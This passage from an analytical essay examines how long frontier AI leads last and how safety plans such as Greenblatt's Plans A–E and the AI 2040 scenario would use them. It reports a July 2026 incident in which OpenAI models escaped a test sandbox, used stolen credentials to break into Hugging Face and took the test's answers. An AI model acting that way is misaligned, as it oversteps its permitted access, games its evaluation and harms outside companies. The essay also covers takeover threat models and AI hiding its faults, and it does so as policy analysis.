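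Public release dates can make a lead look too short or too long, because the leader and its rivals may both have unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview appeared on April 7, 2026, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had a version of it by February 24.

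Most estimates also measure how long ago the leader had its rival's present ability, while L is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same speed. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the rival gains 10, and the rival is 7 points behind. The leader was at the rival's present level six months ago, but the rival will need more than eight months to reach the leader's.

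This difference was large for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Looking backward, scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Looking forward, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027 if their trend continues, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months.

### Leads between companies and countries

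For an American company, the nearest rival is usually another American company. At the end of May 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 159.4, 156.6 and 156.2 on Epoch's index. At the usual rate of progress, Google and Anthropic were two or three months behind OpenAI, a gap well within the index's margin of error. If we count Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated at 161, Anthropic was ahead.

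Positions also change quickly. In figures that begin in April 2024, OpenAI's best model ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the general trend to 5.7 months behind it. Google DeepMind's ranged from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind.

A company can have a longer lead in a single skill. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It wasn't necessarily that far ahead of its nearest rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks after Mythos Preview. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% at building attacks on a web browser's code, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking puzzles, scoring 71% to Mythos Preview's 66%.

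The American lead over China is longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the lead at about four to eight months.

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 briefly made the lead look much shorter. It rivaled the best American models on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and was only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index. But this didn't refute Amodei's estimate, which was about hacking in particular. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at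 hacking than the newest leading models, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Later figures are closer to the older average. An October summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind closed models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

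The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is about the same as the gap between China and the United States. But open models give a careful project many more potential rivals, some of which may have no interest in safety. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough computers can improve the model and remove its safeguards.

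Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies. The paper's best evidence is an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A growing gap in computing power could lengthen the lead, but it hasn't yet produced a 12-month lead.

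### Why leads shrink

A rival that is short of computers can save effort through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of the leader's stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

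One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation may reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If distillation lets a rival get the same results with a quarter of the computing power, a tenfold disadvantage in computing effectively becomes a 2.5-fold one.

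Distillation doesn't require much data. Researchers have transferred many of DeepSeek R1's reasoning skills with about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models learn less this way. R1 scored about 80% on a mathematics competition, and the smallest model trained on its answers scored 29%. A rival also needs its own reinforcement learning to develop the full range of reasoning skills, and it can't distill a model it can't access.

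Theft could remove a lead almost completely. A rival that steals a finished model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so China could get superhuman AI right after American companies build it. A company that slows down to improve its security might therefore have a longer lead when the lead matters most.

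Rivals can also learn from published research, from hiring the leader's staff and from seeing that something is possible. A small team of academics used limited public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Even a rival that knew immediately how to copy a new model might need about three months to train its own. Epoch doubts that copying helps the weaker side much more than the stronger one, because ideas and researchers move in both directions.

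SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory discovers a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. It has seen this with larger models, reasoning and agents. A lead measured just after such a jump could be much longer than the one a careful project has several months later.

Faster research can shorten a lead too. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, once argued that a technological lead of about four months to three years could let one group dominate the world, and that such a lead might well last several years. He later realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, the lead is one year. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs about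 five weeks to discover those 100 ideas, and the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

If the leader makes all its progress in secret, its stock of ideas grows fast enough to keep it a year ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its stock of secret ideas grows too slowly and its lead in time shrinks.

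A leader that uses its own best AI for research might still pull ahead, because its rivals have weaker AI and fewer computers to run it on. According to scaling01, the scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch's index were rising by 18 points a year even when Mythos Preview was excluded, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which also fits this possibility. But scaling01's trends are based on few models, and on Artificial Analysis's index the Chinese trend overtakes the American one in late 2027.

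### What happens when the leader slows down

Rivals that depend on the leader's discoveries will slow down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, though the present gap is four to eight months. Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from and fewer American methods to copy. The estimate implies that without this help they would advance at one third to two thirds of the present American pace.

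This makes L partly a result of what the leader does. A leader that uses all of a six-month lead for safety work may still be some months ahead afterward. mtslive's *America First* goes further and suggests that slowing American models might slow AI everywhere without a treaty, but admits that this is speculation. Nobody has measured what share of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. Chinese laboratories have also invented methods that American laboratories now use, so they would keep making progress if American models slowed.

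American companies would gain this extra time only if they all stopped, because Chinese companies could keep learning from any that continued.

### The atomic bomb and other long leads

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. This four-year lead is several times as long as any recent national lead in AI. Historians usually estimate that it would have been one or two years longer without espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design.

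Even with the stolen bomb design, Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would skip the equivalent work, because the expensive training would already be done. The thief would still need chips, the nearest equivalent to uranium, to run many copies.

American intelligence also overestimated the lead. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, about four years after the Soviets tested one. A careful project that plans to use all of its lead could make the same mistake and still be partway through its safety work when a rival catches up.

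The bomb was also unusual in how much worse the alternative was. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that a country without nuclear weapons had only ordinary bombs, while a country without the best stealth bomber still had aircraft that were almost as good. Today's AI is more like the aircraft, since a model seven months behind can do most of the same work. If AI made a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky expects, a model that far behind could no longer do most of what the leading one does.

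Kokotajlo also looked for technology projects that were at least three years ahead of serious competitors. People suggested Google's search engine and the Xerox PARC laboratory, which developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s. PARC's researchers had much better computers than anyone else until mass production gave ordinary businesses equally good ones. Someone also said that a few people were more than ten years ahead in a type of software for analyzing maps and networks.

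Several of the examples were less impressive than they first appeared. NASA may have been 50 years ahead in landing people on the Moon, but mostly because nobody else thought it was worth the money. One person warned that it's often hard to tell a project far ahead of its competitors from one "off on a weird tangent". The answers show that leads of several years are possible, but they don't show how common such leads are, because Kokotajlo was looking for examples. AI also has well-funded competition, which many of the examples lacked.

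### Recent leads and the two-year estimate

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Yudkowsky's 2017 minimum of two extra years for a long project is one possible answer.

If all two years of safety work remain at the end and the project then needs three months to become secure, a lead of L months is enough only if the work goes at least 24/(L − 3) times as fast as usual. The last column below assumes that a quarter of the work can't be sped up.

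| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up needed | Speed-up of the rest if a quarter is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Leading American companies, May 2026 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 months | Middle of the AI Futures Project's range for China | 8 times | Impossible |
| 9 months | Ahmed's upper figure for China | 4 times | Impossible |
| 12 months | China's time to catch up if the US halted | 2.7 times | 6 times |
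| 24 months | Top of the range Anthropic thinks possible | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

None of the leads measured in 2026 is long enough for the necessary safety research at its ordinary pace. The longest current estimate, 12 months, would be enough only if safety research sped up somewhat more than METR found capability research had at Anthropic. A single company can't count on 12 months, because its American rivals could catch up in about three.

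## Expert plans for using a lead

Several researchers have written plans for what a careful project should do with a lead. Some of them also estimate the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems with bad goals permanently take power away from people. Comparing their estimates for long and short leads shows roughly how much they think extra time would reduce this risk.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

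In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sorted possible scenarios by how much governments and companies are willing to do. The more they are willing to do, the more time there is for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes a serious effort | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
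| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Under Plan A, countries invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly. Under Plan C, the leading company spends its lead on alignment, then hands off to AI systems the work of making later AI systems safe. This handoff would have to be quick, and the result might be "janky". Under Plan D, a few people with limited computing power try to get useful safety research out of AI while the rest of the company races. Under Plan E, the most useful thing left to do is persuade people to take the danger seriously.

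Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Extra time explains only part of this difference, because the countries in Plan A also contribute money and computers and are prepared to stop. A company with ten years but no interest in safety would probably spend them making its AI more capable.

In the earlier example, with two years of safety work left, even nine months, the most Plan C allows, would require a fourfold speed-up, while Plan A would leave more than seven years to spare. Greenblatt weighed how likely and how dangerous each situation was, and still concluded that people should concentrate on Plans C and D. In that case, much depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

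### What an extra year might buy

Gan's figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that beats top human experts, and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. If the US government made its companies limit their risk, the forecasters thought the chance of takeover would fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

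The group expects pacing by the United States alone to gain at most about a year, so in this example about a year of well-used time makes a difference of 35 percentage points. The forecasters offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

They also worked out what the 40% would mean for a regulator. If three companies share the risk, each could have an average chance of about 1% a month of causing a takeover. That limit fits a period of 18 months, over which the total chance would be 42%. But if pacing stretches the period to 30 months, the same limit allows a 60% chance. Keeping the total at 40% would then require a limit of just under 0.6% a month.

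Even 1% a month is a very high risk to permit. US aviation rules allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The 1% limit is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and it applies to a disaster that could kill everyone. The forecasters also made the comparison with aircraft, and warned that keeping the risk down to even 1% might be extremely difficult while AI was improving so fast.

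AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the group's preferred outcome, an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also includes Plans A to D, which roughly follow Greenblatt's, and Plan S, which would shut down advanced AI development. In Plan C, the United States gives up part of its lead for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that this would mean slowing down by only a few months, because the lead over China was about six months.

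Kokotajlo doesn't think a few months would be enough. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said aligning a superintelligence would probably take more than a year. He expects developers will have to stop several times along the way and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Like Yudkowsky, he worries that an AI may hide its faults until it is too late to correct them.

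He thought even a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years. In the formula for the required margin, W/m would still be a few years even with an enormous m. No lead measured in 2026 was close to that long.

Even a decade of lead leaves a lot of danger in these estimates. Kokotajlo put the chance of a total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, about twice Greenblatt's figure for a takeover. If every year of lead reduced the danger in the same proportion as the year that takes it from 75% to 40%, ten years would bring it down to about 0.1%. The planners' much higher figures imply that later years reduce the danger less than the first, or that some dangers, such as an agreement breaking down, don't go away with time.

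### A plan for a leader up to a year ahead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the people behind *AI 2040*, also wrote a roadmap for a single company in roughly the position of Plan C. They imagine a responsible leader whose rivals will overtake it within one to 12 months if it stops. Its managers are willing to pay heavily for safety, for example by slowing down for several months, but they are still biased towards going ahead. The plan has four phases:

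1. The company prepares while AI is too weak to be a major danger by itself or to transform safety research. This phase has already begun. It lasts until AI makes the labor of AI research about three times as fast.
2. The company goes on improving its AI and gets as much safety work out of it as it can. By now a model might be able to scheme against its developers and cause serious trouble.
3. The company pauses. It stops making its AI more capable in general and spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and good at safety research.
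4. The company hands off to the AI, which from then on does virtually all the work of building safe successors and makes the strategic decisions.

The pause begins when the AI has enough general ability to do AI research and the ongoing safety research without people. Nobody knows at that point whether it can be trusted to do this work, so the company uses the pause to find out and to correct what it can.

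This plan requires less of the company than finishing a friendly superintelligence. The first AI to take over only has to be good and wise enough to make its successor better than itself. Suppose each generation of AI removes a fifth of the faults in its goals before it builds the next. After ten generations, only 11% of the original faults remain. If each generation instead makes the faults a fifth worse, they grow to six times their original size. W, the safety work that remains, could be much smaller if the company only needs to build a first AI that starts the improvement. But the company would have to know whether the faults were shrinking or growing, and that might be hard to see in the first generation.

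The roadmap also reserves some of the lead for after the handoff. The AI still has to make every successor safe, and rivals that skip this work may be catching up. If a company is nine months ahead and pauses for seven, its AI has two months of the lead left. An AI that works much faster than people could do a lot in that time, though the rivals' AI would be fast too.

Greenblatt and Larsen recommend pausing late because safety research should go faster with better AI. Suppose a company can pause for five months. If it pauses when AI makes safety work twice as fast, it gets ten months' worth of work done. If it waits until the work is eight times as fast, it gets 40 months' worth done. By waiting, it can also study the system it will rely on.

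Greenblatt and Larsen would not wait even longer before stopping, because they think people's understanding would by then be the bottleneck. A more capable AI could produce research faster, but the company would have to hold it back until people had checked the results. They would go further before stopping if it turned out that the AI's ability limited the work and the company could still keep the AI under control.

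All this depends on the danger being fairly low until the pause begins. Gan's baseline favors an early pause because it assumes that advanced models are dangerous just to operate. The roadmap itself allows some exceptions. A company with an unusually large lead could stop earlier and still have enough time later. If security is poor and rivals advance mostly by taking the leader's models and methods, the leader gives up almost nothing by slowing down early.

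Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because a company with a year or less doesn't have the resources for a high degree of safety. They also expect real companies to do worse than the plan. A company may race past the point where it ought to pause, and then keep people nominally in charge after the research has become too fast for them to follow. It would then hand off without deciding to, and they would rather it chose the moment deliberately.

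More time would make other plans possible, such as emulating human brains on computers so that the emulated minds could work at the speed of AI and check its research. The roadmap suggests, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years from the arrival of fairly powerful AI, even with a huge effort. The plan is nearly hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

A careful company could also stop improving its AI and let a rival overtake it. It would then put all its staff and computers into safety research and give the results to whoever was ahead. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, included this option in a plan he wrote for an imagined company. Giving up the lead would show governments and competitors that the company was serious, since few companies would do so just for appearances. The company would no longer need a lead, because it would not be building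 the final AI.

The research helps only if the new leader uses it. If the safer methods are expensive and the race is close, the leader may ignore them. Yudkowsky's 2013 objection also applies: he knew of no method that would make a powerful AI friendly regardless of how it was built. That objection is weaker now that the leading companies build similar neural networks, because methods that work for one may work for another. Greenblatt and Larsen doubted that a company would choose this option anyway, because chief executives want to stay ahead. They also warned that a company that would rather not stop would find it convenient to believe that its rivals would waste the research.

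### Late months and early months

The AI Futures Project would also rather have a given amount of extra time late in AI development than early. AI is more dangerous then, so rushing does more harm, and AI is better at helping with alignment. This affects how a government should slow companies down. The group considered a rule under which companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The rule would gain a lot of time, but most of that time would come while AI was still relatively weak.

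Another rule would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the first rule, this would allow faster progress at low levels of ability and slower progress at high ones. In principle, the group prefers a direct limit on risk, which would let a company move quickly when it had good evidence of safety and require it to stop otherwise. That rule needs outside assessors who can estimate the risk competently and resist pressure from the companies.

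An early pause can even shorten the later period when developers most need time, because if companies keep buying computers during the pause, progress will be faster when it ends. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every seven months, so it would grow about 3.3 times in a year. At Kokotajlo's rate, if getting from automated coding to expert-beating AI would otherwise take 18 months, it would take about ten after a one-year pause. The pause would therefore delay the final AI by only four months, and developers would have eight fewer months in the period when they most need them.

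This calculation assumes that investors will keep paying for computers that companies can't use for training, but they may stop. *AI 2040* proposes a more drastic solution. If the agreement ever collapses, the two countries would destroy the data centers built since it began.

A government also has good reasons to start early. If it waits for the right moment, it may change its mind, or may not recognize the moment until AI is well past it. Pacing takes practice, and a first attempt will probably go badly. Some of the AI Futures Project's members think slowing down sharply now would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. Their median dates for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, which explains part of the disagreement. They all support trying out a moderate slowdown immediately.

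Their ten-year plan also puts its long pause late. AI would improve quickly until it reached the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, then stay there for years while it worked on alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained in *Introducing Plan A* why they don't wait longer. One reason is that agreements break down. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the group calculated that a secret project using those chips could reach an intelligence explosion in a little over a decade. Eventually, better chips and methods would let someone train a dangerous AI on equipment that a university could afford.

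All these plans depend on how long the lead will be when AI development reaches the dangerous stage, which nobody can observe today. A company that is six months ahead now may be only two months ahead by then. The source of the lead also matters. The leader gets more time if its rivals have slowed down, but if it has sped up instead, it may have pushed them to hurry too, and everyone reaches the dangerous stage sooner.

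### How much weight the estimates can bear

Most of these plans come from a small circle of people. A forum discussion, *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, lists the scenario's six authors, who include Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo. Given this overlap, it is unsurprising that Greenblatt's estimate for Plan E and the AI Futures Project's estimate for full speed are both 75%, and the two estimates are closer to one judgment than to two independent ones. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained about the lack of detailed public plans in *What's the short timeline plan?*, where he thanked Greenblatt and Clymer, among others, for comments.

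Some of them have good records as forecasters. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. That is a reason to take his views on the speed of AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence that he is right about the danger, because nobody has yet built an AI that could take over, so nobody can check whether the 75% estimate was right.

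Other experts' estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, estimated 10% to 20% and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

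None of these figures depends on the length of anyone's lead, so they can't show how much a lead would help, but they do affect what it is worth. If the risk at full speed is 15%, and a year of pacing reduces it in the same proportion as in the AI Futures Project's example, the risk would fall to 8%. A fall of seven percentage points could still justify a year's delay, but the case is weaker than with a fall of 35.

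Many critics reject the assumption that superintelligence will arrive soon and quickly. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that he hardly knew where to start with *AI 2040*, because he doesn't share the intuition behind it, that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The writer Ramez Naam thinks steeply diminishing returns make a rapid explosion of AI research improbable. If these critics are right, the last few months before general AI have no special importance, and a careful project could fix problems as it went along. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence against Naam's view, although an explosion would require a much larger speedup.

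Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic quoted by thezvi, expects alignment to keep improving along with ability because customers want it. He asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, safe. This is a strong argument against stopping early. Larsen replied that *AI 2040* doesn't recommend stopping early, since AI would first advance quickly to the level of top experts. Tabarrok answered that its main recommendation was still to gain time. But if developers learn mostly from the models they have, as his example suggests, they should learn more from a pause when they have a much more capable model.

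Nate Soares objects to the late pause from the opposite direction. He called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back away from building superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He would prefer to shut development down, though he thinks attempting Plan A might uncover evidence that persuades governments to do so.

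He disagrees with Greenblatt and Larsen about whether an AI can be capable enough to do the hardest safety research and still be safe enough to use. Experiments with today's agents can't settle the question, because those agents work best on problems with a clear score. If no such AI is possible, the supposedly most valuable months in the roadmap are worth very little, and a project would do better to use its lead to gain time for everyone.

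Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said he couldn't tell whether AI would remain a normal technology or become superintelligent by around 2030. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. People who expect no such events would lose nothing by agreeing. thezvi liked the idea but doubted anyone would keep the promise, since developers had already passed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

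## What developers and governments have done to gain time

A careful project can gain time by getting further ahead of its rivals or by getting everyone to slow down. It can get ahead without anyone else's agreement, but it has to hurry before finishing its safety work. A general slowdown could last much longer than today's leads, but only if the rivals take part.

### The case for staying in front

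Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. Its *2028* paper argues that in a close race governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind, and companies skip safety tests to release models sooner, which game theory also predicts. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

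Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Independent testers would examine the coalition's largest models, and governments could block any that posed an unacceptable risk of hacking, biological attack, loss of control or dangerously fast AI research. These rules would stop other American companies from cutting corners on safety, while the chip controls would keep Chinese companies well behind.

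It is hard to see when such a leader would use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's paper describes the competition with China as a contest with no finish line, so the leader would always have a reason to stay ahead.

A developer that competes for first place also spurs its rivals on, as Anthropic does by racing to superintelligence. Anthropic's strategy, which it calls a "race to the top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and rely on competition for staff and customers to spread them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this can work but notes that a company can set a good example from second place.

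### The case against racing

In *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025), the cryptographer Wei Dai returned to an argument he first made in 2004 against the Singularity Institute's plan to build a friendly AI itself. He thinks a small team working fast and in secret can't check its own work well enough. In cryptography, researchers have broken widely used systems years after someone published a proof of their security, because the proof relied on a false assumption. Those proofs were public and many people had good reason to look for mistakes in them, whereas a secret AI project would have a harder problem and far fewer people checking its work.

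Dai also doubts that the winner could make itself secure. The institute later considered building an AI for one limited task that would stop everyone else. Its standard example was to "burn all the GPUs", the chips that train AI. Dai replied that the race would restart the next day, with everyone making new chips. If so, V, the time a project needs to become secure against rivals, could be indefinitely long.

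Dai's opponents in the discussion answered that every other project would have the same faults. They said a democratic international project could also miss hidden safety problems and put a few people in a position to seize power, and that if it waited for the whole world's consent, someone else would build the AI first. One commenter thought that nobody should build general AI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a project with a real solution might be right to go first. This is the best reply to Dai, but it helps only a project that can tell whether its solution is real.

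Yudkowsky and Soares reject racing altogether in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on their book's website. They argue that good intentions make no difference if nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its developers want. AI developers have no equivalent of the safety manual that the operators at Chernobyl had, and neglected, for a well-understood reactor.

Their argument holds only if a careful project has almost no chance of success. Kutasov and colleagues found that training choices greatly changed how present models behaved, so a developer's care matters at today's level of ability. If a careful project had a 20% chance of success with superintelligence and a careless one had 5%, it would matter who won, though stopping could still be much better than either.

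In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) observed that people worried about AI were willing to try designing a machine that could safely take over the world, yet dismissed persuading others not to build dangerous ones as too ambitious. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technology. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic engineering of people, although they have no explicit agreement against it and it might make them more competitive.

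None of these technologies offered its first developer a realistic hope of lasting power over everyone else. A slowdown might also affect the most careful companies first and leave the reckless ones in front. Grace replies that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them. A later AI Impacts post argues that AI developers are competing hard at something that won't win them what they want. But in Tan's model, a country that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous AI anyway may still prefer to go first, even if it understands the danger.

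In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute present a draft treaty to solve this problem. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries. Even the joint pause might be slightly too short for the project in the earlier example, which needs 27 months without any speed-up.

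Their treaty would therefore cover the whole world. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues think this would work technically if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

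### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is the clearest promise any leading developer has made to give up a race. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the mission was for general AI to go well and that OpenAI did not have to be the one to build it.

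There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause, though its condition may be closer to being met. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. That might happen shortly before general AI arrives. OpenAI would still have to decide that a rival was careful enough and likely enough to succeed, and a company near the front can easily conclude that no rival qualifies.

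Keeping the promise would also remove only one competitor. In May 2026 Google and Anthropic had almost equal scores on Epoch AI's index, so if OpenAI had stopped competing to help Anthropic, Google would still have been just as close behind. The clause could create a long lead only if several companies adopted it and chose to help the same project.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI now favors many competing developers with common safety standards over a race with a single winner. OpenAI would keep competing under that approach.

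### The July breach and the employees' letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked other companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype found an unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the hacking test they were supposed to be solving. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

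Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Some outside experts thought the breach might have reached the "critical" level of risk at which OpenAI has promised to stop development until it has better controls, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

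In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said had a "real competitive cost". Both this pause and the one in July followed security failures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's account of several incidents before the September pause. Published accounts don't include the length of either pause, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead OpenAI gave up.

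A week after the July disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It warns that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

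thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures soon after publication, and the total later passed 1,300. An early count found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their AI staff. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan signed for Anthropic, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

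Nate Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, and that security measures would not contain a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and justified, because it let people with very different fears sign. It also let companies endorse the letter without giving anything up.

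### Proposed rules for slowing down

In response to the letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to control the pace of its own companies. The government would start with the simplest and move on to better but more difficult ones, using either the second or the third but not both.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
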